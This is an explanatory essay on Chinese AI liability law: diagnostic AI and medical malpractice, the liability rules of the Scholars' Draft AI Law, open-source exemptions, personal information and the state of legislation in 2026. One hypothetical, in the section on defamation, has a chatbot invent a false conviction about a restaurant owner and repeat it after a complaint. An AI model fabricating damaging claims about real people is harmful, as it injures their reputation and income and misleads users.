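Under Article 1218, in the Civil Code's chapter on medical harm, the hospital pays if it or its staff were at fault. Article 1219 requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and other special procedures. Article 1220 relaxes this in emergencies. The main test of fault, in Article 1221, is whether the staff met the standard of care that medicine had reached at the time. Under Article 1222 the law presumes fault if the hospital broke treatment rules or hid, lost or falsified records.

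Article 1223 covers defective drugs and medical devices. The patient can claim from the producer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays for the producer's defect can recover the money. If a diagnostic program counts as a medical device, a patient can claim that the doctor was careless or that the program was defective.

Zheng published *诊疗人工智能的医疗损害责任* ("Liability for medical harm from diagnostic AI") in the journal *中国法学* in 2023. Zheng's general causation test of 2024 can also be applied to hospitals. Most diagnostic AI is assistive, so a doctor's decision comes between the program's error and the patient's injury, and the producer can argue that this decision was the real cause. Regulators have encouraged that view. Chen and Wang (2024) report in *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新* that most countries treat medical AI as an aid, so a doctor signs off the result and bears legal responsibility for it.

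### Following a wrong diagnosis and overriding a right one

Suppose a program marks a shadow on a patient's lung as harmless. The doctor agrees, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer. Under Article 1221, the patient must show that a competent doctor would have caught the cancer. Since that is the test, the doctor probably cannot defend herself just by citing the program's result. But if the shadow was so faint that most competent doctors would have missed it, she was not at fault.

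In a second case, the program marks the shadow as probable cancer and the doctor dismisses it as an old scar. The program was right, but this alone does not prove she was careless. She probably met the standard if she compared the scan with one from five years earlier and found the same shadow, but probably did not if she closed the alert without looking.

An article on how doctors and medical AI should work together, *人机协作的法律形态及过失认定* (2025), would change these answers as the technology improves. While AI only assists, doctors must still do all the work they would have done without it, including weighing the patient's other symptoms. AI may lead the diagnosis once it has a significant and comprehensive advantage over human doctors and is fully suitable for clinical use. Doctors should then carry out its decisions, and may change them only through a careful procedure and with sufficient reason.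 If the AI makes an obvious error, they should call in other experts before taking the final decision. For the two doctors this would mean roughly the following:

| | Doctor follows a wrong AI diagnosis | Doctor overrides a right one |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | At fault if a competent check would have caught the error | Not at fault if she had sound medical reasons |
| AI leads | Not at fault unless the error was obvious | At fault unless she followed a careful procedure and had sufficient reason |

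The argument for the second row is that patients are worse off if doctors keep overruling a program that is usually better than they are. But a program can beat doctors on average and still do badly with rare diseases or one hospital's scanners. A doctor on a night shift cannot be expected to work out when the program is better, so some authority would have to decide this for each use. Chen and Wang report that the World Health Organization has recommended independent use of AI in diagnosing tuberculosis, which is a partial precedent.

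The Scholars' Draft would rule out the second row. Its Article 72 allows AI decisions to serve only as a reference in medical activities, and requires those who use AI in medical services to hold the proper licences. The advantage is that a human always answers for the diagnosis. However, a doctor who overrules a very reliable program would be liable only if the patient can prove that she was careless.

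Liu Ruishuang takes a middle position and would keep the existing rules as long as AI does not fundamentally change who acts and what causes the harm. Once highly autonomous AI does change this, Liu would have the legislature impose compliance duties on its operators and create a standard of "reasonable AI", comparable to that of the reasonable doctor.

### The hospital and the producer

A hospital can be at fault even if its doctor was not, for example if it never tested the program on its own scanners. *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests what care might involve. In these guidelines, experts from nearly 30 Chinese institutions recommend that hospitals check whether the language model DeepSeek or a similar AI system suits their medical needs before using it, train staff, and monitor the system's performance afterwards. The guidelines are not law, but a patient's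 lawyer could use them to argue that a hospital did not take enough care.

A patient suing the producer does not have to prove carelessness but must prove a defect, and a wrong diagnosis alone does not prove one. If a program misses 5 cancers in 100 and good radiologists miss 10, it is hard to call the program unreasonably dangerous because of one missed tumour. The patient would need to show something more specific, such as poor performance on a type of scan the producer recommended it for. In *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (2024) propose keeping medical AI in the category of assistive products but reducing the patient's burden of proof and widening the group of producers who can be liable.

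Under Zheng's application liability, if a legislature classed diagnostic AI as high-risk, the provider or user would be liable even without fault, and the patient would no longer have to show that the doctor should have followed the program or overridden it. Hospitals and producers could still dispute that point when dividing the compensation between them. The patient would still have to prove that the error caused the harm, which is often difficult in cancer cases because the disease might have progressed even with a correct diagnosis.

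## The design of a Chinese AI law, generative AI and personal information

Zheng does not expect one statute to settle the problems raised by both self-driving cars and diagnostic programs, because those problems are so different. Zheng's signed piece in the May 2024 forum distinguishes an AI law, meaning a single statute, from AI legislation, meaning all the rules on AI. Zheng thinks the statute should state what is settled and leave the rest open for later laws to fill in.

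### What one statute can do

Zheng argues that the law should include ethical principles that people already agree on, local rules that have worked well, and answers to the industry's main practical problems, such as legal liability and compliance duties.

Zheng gives three reasons for leaving gaps in an AI law. First, even the Civil Code has many gaps, although its subject is far older. Second, an AI law would mix public and private law, and scholars have yet to agree on its basic concepts. Third, one law can hardly cover all three layers of AI that the 2023 article separates: the technology, its elements (such as data), and its applications.

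In the case of a face-recognition gate at a block of flats, the technology is the general method of recognising patterns, the elements include the photographs used to train the system, and the application is the gate itself. A dispute might concern an element, such as who owns the photographs, or the application, such as whether residents may insist on using a key.

For the elements, Zheng would collect useful existing rules in the AI law but leave property rights in data to later legislation, because there is no consensus on them. Zheng points to the EU's AI Act, which regulates training data but leaves remedies for misuse of personal data to the EU's data protection law. For applications, Zheng suggests a chapter on typical problems, with clauses that apply unless another law provides otherwise.

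Two of Zheng's co-drafters on the Scholars' Draft hold similar views. Zhang Linghan's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024) also favours a law of general provisions that the legislature improves step by step. Han Xuzhi, writing in the same forum as Zheng, argues that the AI law should regulate only the development, provision and use of AI products and services, and that splitting it up by elements would defeat its purpose. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) likewise recommends small, quick steps, since the damage from a badly designed uniform law could be hard to undo.

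The difficulty with this plan is that a gap in the AI law still has legal effects. If the law did not specify who pays for harm from high-risk AI, the Civil Code's fault rule would apply. Zheng lists liability among the problems the law should address, but the subject is hardly settled, as the Scholars' Draft shows.

### Liability in the Scholars' Draft

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published the draft on 16 March 2024, and its English translation is titled *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The draft has a chapter on nine special fields, from courts and news to social credit, much as Zheng recommends. These are its main rules on compensation:

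- Under Article 85, a provider is liable if its AI causes harm and it has failed in a duty under the law. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Compensation limits in other laws apply, except where the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence.
- Under Article 86, users are liable if they are at fault. Developers and providers who neglected their duties are liable too, and other laws take precedence.
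- Article 88 keeps product liability. A provider or user who has compensated the victim can recover the money from the producer and seller of a defective product. If the provider or user is also the producer and seller, the victim can choose which set of rules to use.
- Article 89 allows punitive damages in serious cases if the defendant knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing. It also covers services, while the Civil Code's rule on punitive damages for defective products requires death or serious injury to health.
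- Article 91 lets victims claim directly from the insurer if the provider or user has insurance. The draft encourages insurance but does not require it.

Suppose software that adds chlorine to a city's drinking water makes an error and 50 people fall ill. The software would probably be critical AI, because Article 50 includes systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Under Article 85, the provider would owe nothing if it proved it had taken proper care, though the victims could still sue the producer over a defect. Under the no-fault rule in Zheng's article on application liability, proof of care would not help the defendant if the law classed the software as high-risk.

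Critical AI and high-risk AI are not exactly the same category. A foundation model can be critical AI because of its computing power, number of parameters or scale of use, even if people mostly use it for low-risk tasks such as writing recipes, so it need not be high-risk in a claim for damages. The draft also applies presumed fault only to providers, so the waterworks, as a user, would be liable only if it was at fault. Zheng would sometimes make the user the first defendant, in which case the stricter standard could apply to the waterworks.

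Zhang Linghan's contribution to the forum suggests why the draft is milder. Zhang wanted the law to lighten providers' duties, including liability, so that companies have room to make mistakes. Zheng's stricter proposal came out a few months after the draft, but the timing does not show whether Zheng had changed position or had compromised with the other drafters.

### Free and open-source AI

Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law. Han justifies this by the lack of control over later use, the reason Shen Weixing gave for the Supreme People's Court's exemption, and adds that extra duties would harm open-source development. Read literally, the article would exempt even a very large foundation model from the duties for critical AI if its maker released it free and open-source.

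The exclusion is compatible with Zheng's rejection of a separate open-source defence in the article on product liability, because Article 95 only stops the AI law from applying. The Civil Code's product rules would still apply to a company that sells a drone with a free obstacle-detection program. They could also apply to the program's author if a court counted the author as a producer. A competing unofficial draft, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would reduce or remove liability for free open-source AI only under certain conditions.

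### A chatbot that defames a restaurant owner

Suppose Gao runs a restaurant in Chengdu. A competitor uses a chatbot to write dozens of posts falsely claiming that she was convicted of selling spoiled meat. She loses bookings worth 10,000 yuan before she finds out and complains to the chatbot's provider. The provider ignores her, the competitor generates more posts, and she loses another 30,000 yuan.

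Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft adapts a rule that Chinese law already applies to internet platforms. Gao must identify herself and provide some initial evidence. The provider must then forward her complaint to the competitor with a warning, and take timely measures such as blocking the prompts or closing the account. Since the provider did nothing, she can claim the later 30,000 yuan from either the provider or the competitor. Only the competitor owes the first 10,000 yuan, unless the provider knew or should have known what the competitor was doing.

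Now suppose no competitor is involved. A customer planning a wedding asks about the restaurant, the chatbot invents the conviction, and the customer books elsewhere. Article 87 fits badly here because it is written for cases where a user has done something wrong. Gao would have to rely on Article 85 and a breach of duty, probably the duty in Article 47 to take measures against generating false and harmful information. One invented conviction does not prove that the provider took no such measures. Her case would be much stronger if the chatbot repeated the claim after she complained.

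Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that the existing notice rule applies directly to generative AI. Screenshots of the conversation would be enough to identify the falsehood, and the person complaining need not be the victim. After a complaint, the provider would mainly have to stop the falsehood from recurring, for a limited time and as far as the technology and its business model allow. This approach would suit Gao's second case better than Article 87 does.

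*生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article on the liability of generative AI providers, is more sceptical and finds that notice-and-delete rules fail systematically. Unlike a post that a platform can delete, a chatbot's falsehood may reappear in new words for the next user. The article proposes keeping fault liability and requiring providers to actively prevent harm as well as respond to complaints.

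A notice rule can also lead providers to block true information. A restaurant owner who really has a criminal conviction could complain, and Article 87 gives users no procedure for contesting the complaint. Xu Wei does not consider this omission a sufficient reason to reject the notice rule. That view is easier to accept if the provider has to check the evidence before it blocks anything.

If the chatbot runs on another company's foundation model, Article 90 places liability on those who build on the model or use what others have built. The foundation model's provider shares it only if it knew or should have known that they were using the model for illegal activities and failed to act. An invented conviction would rarely meet that test, even if the error came from the foundation model. But the article requires the two companies to have a contract covering legal liability, so the chatbot company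 could try to negotiate a right to recover its losses. The rule is in tension with Cheng Ying's objection to burdening service providers, although Cheng was one of the drafters.

The standard of liability could depend on whether the company running the chatbot owns the model. A company that uses its own very large model provides critical AI, so the law would presume that it was at fault. A small company that rents the same model might not count as a provider of critical AI, and Gao would then have to show that it breached its duty.

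### Zheng's proposals and Zhu's alternative

In his forum piece, Zheng names copyright as the typical legal problem of generative AI. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use must differ from the material's original purpose and must not unreasonably harm the owner, and the developer must clearly mark the source.

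Zheng's two general proposals on liability would also affect Gao. Zheng accepts that AI output can sometimes be a product, but product liability would probably not help Gao, because a false statement about a conviction mainly harms her reputation and poses little danger to people or property. Application liability is more promising because it covers services. If a legislature classed chatbots as limited-risk, the defendant would have to prove that it was not at fault.

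Zhu proposes presuming that processors of personal information are at fault, which would often lead to the same result however risky the chatbot is. The chatbot's provider would presumably count as a processor, since it handles Gao's name and a supposed fact about her. Zhu would also have courts weigh the competing interests when deciding liability. For this kind of harm, Zhu's test seems easier to apply than a risk level, because the Personal Information Protection Law already presumes fault for such processors.

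Zhu also deals with cases in which nobody can tell whose conduct produced the falsehood. Under Article 1254 of the Civil Code, if an object falls from a building and nobody can identify who dropped it, the occupants who might have done so must compensate the victim. Zhu would apply this by analogy to the providers and users who might have caused the false output. Gao would then receive some compensation even if she could not prove causation. But the analogy is hard on users, because an occupant can prove that he was away that day, while a user may be unable to prove that the wording of a question did not affect the answer.

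Even if Gao wins, she may not receive much. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (Xu Wei, 2025) argues that providers should usually pay modest damages because they are at most negligent and few people see each answer. Xu would exclude downstream harm from the generated content, which might rule out Gao's lost bookings. Instead of apologising, the provider could send a correction to the users who saw the falsehood. A prompt correction might be worth more to a restaurant owner than a small payment, but it would not recover the lost wedding booking.

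### Personal information

Article 34 of the Scholars' Draft gives Gao another option. It requires developers and providers to deal promptly with people's requests to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their personal information, so she could ask for a correction without proving any loss. It is less clear how this would apply to a language model, which may have no stored record of the false conviction to correct. The best available remedy may be a filter that stops the chatbot from repeating the claim.

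Under the same article, providers may not collect unnecessary personal information from people who use AI, unlawfully keep inputs that identify them, or unlawfully pass those inputs on. Providers need consent or another legal basis to use AI to analyse someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit. Under Article 74, companies should prefer a method without biometric data if it works equally well, such as a key card instead of the face-recognition gate.

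Liu Xianquan (2025), in *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护*, a study of privacy in criminal law, warns that consent may give weak protection because people may come to accept default settings instead of making informed decisions about their privacy. Large models can also turn many harmless details into information that identifies a person. Someone might tell a chatbot about a new diet, a weekly appointment and a change in working hours, and the model could infer an illness they never mentioned. Article 34 partly addresses this problem by restricting the analysis of data as well as its collection. But it allows analysis with consent, which a company could still seek through terms of service that few people read.

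In Zheng's scheme, data is an element of AI, so most of the detail would belong in data law and the AI law could be short. Article 34 does often refer to duties "in accordance with law". But a general reference to data law does not explain how to correct a falsehood in a language model, and an AI law would be the natural place to explain it.

### The objection to risk management

Zheng's levels of liability and the draft's category of critical AI both depend on sorting AI by risk. Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), objects that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing them allows some harm. Lin would treat the AI law partly as a law on science, which would respect researchers' autonomy and remove barriers to their work, and partly as a law on applications, which would create new rights and let regulators experiment.

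Sun Xiaoxia's 2026 essay on Chinese AI legislation also rejects starting from a list of risks. Sun thinks the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how well it judges, and the task people give it. A system that acts efficiently but judges badly may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a court. Sun would therefore match the rules to the system's stage of development as well as its field of use.

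The draft partly answers these objections. Article 61 requires regulators to adjust the grades as technology and uses change. The draft also gives people rights that do not depend on the grade, such as the right under Article 35 to reject a decision made by AI alone when an AI product may significantly affect their interests. Grading can also serve aims other than controlling risk. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, would make trust the main purpose of an AI law and still keep grading and classification.

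Lin's point about tolerated harm is a good argument against relying on regulation alone, but it also supports Zheng's interest in compensation. If regulators allow a system they know will sometimes injure people, somebody has to pay for those injuries. Lin's point about classification is harder to answer, since a wrong grade could change the outcome of a lawsuit. But Sun's approach has the same problem, because Sun admits that there is no clear standard for judgement in a machine. Sun also favours strict liability where lives are at stake, a position close to Zheng's proposal for high-risk AI.

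### The status of the AI law in late 2026

In the 2024 forum piece, Zheng thought a unified AI law was close because the State Council's 2023 plan included preparations to submit a bill. By early December 2026, China still had no such law. IT Home (2026) reported in *国家发改委* that the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, said on 31 July that it would speed up work on one. On 4 November, the day after another of the agency's press conferences, Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that China would speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation.

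These statements give no date for a vote. Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026) lists the laws that the National People's Congress Standing Committee adopted on 6 November, on subjects such as cross-border corruption and Antarctica. None is a general AI law, though the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

More specific rules are arriving before a general AI law. Local AI laws are already testing ideas for later national safety rules, according to Liaowang (2026) in *AI立法地方探路*. Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026) notes that the draft traffic law has a chapter on self-driving vehicles. Caiwen (2026) reported in *国家数据局* that on 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft data rules for AI that would bar AI companies from infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright. Zheng expected a general law to leave gaps for such rules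 to fill, but its drafters may now have to fit it around existing rules.
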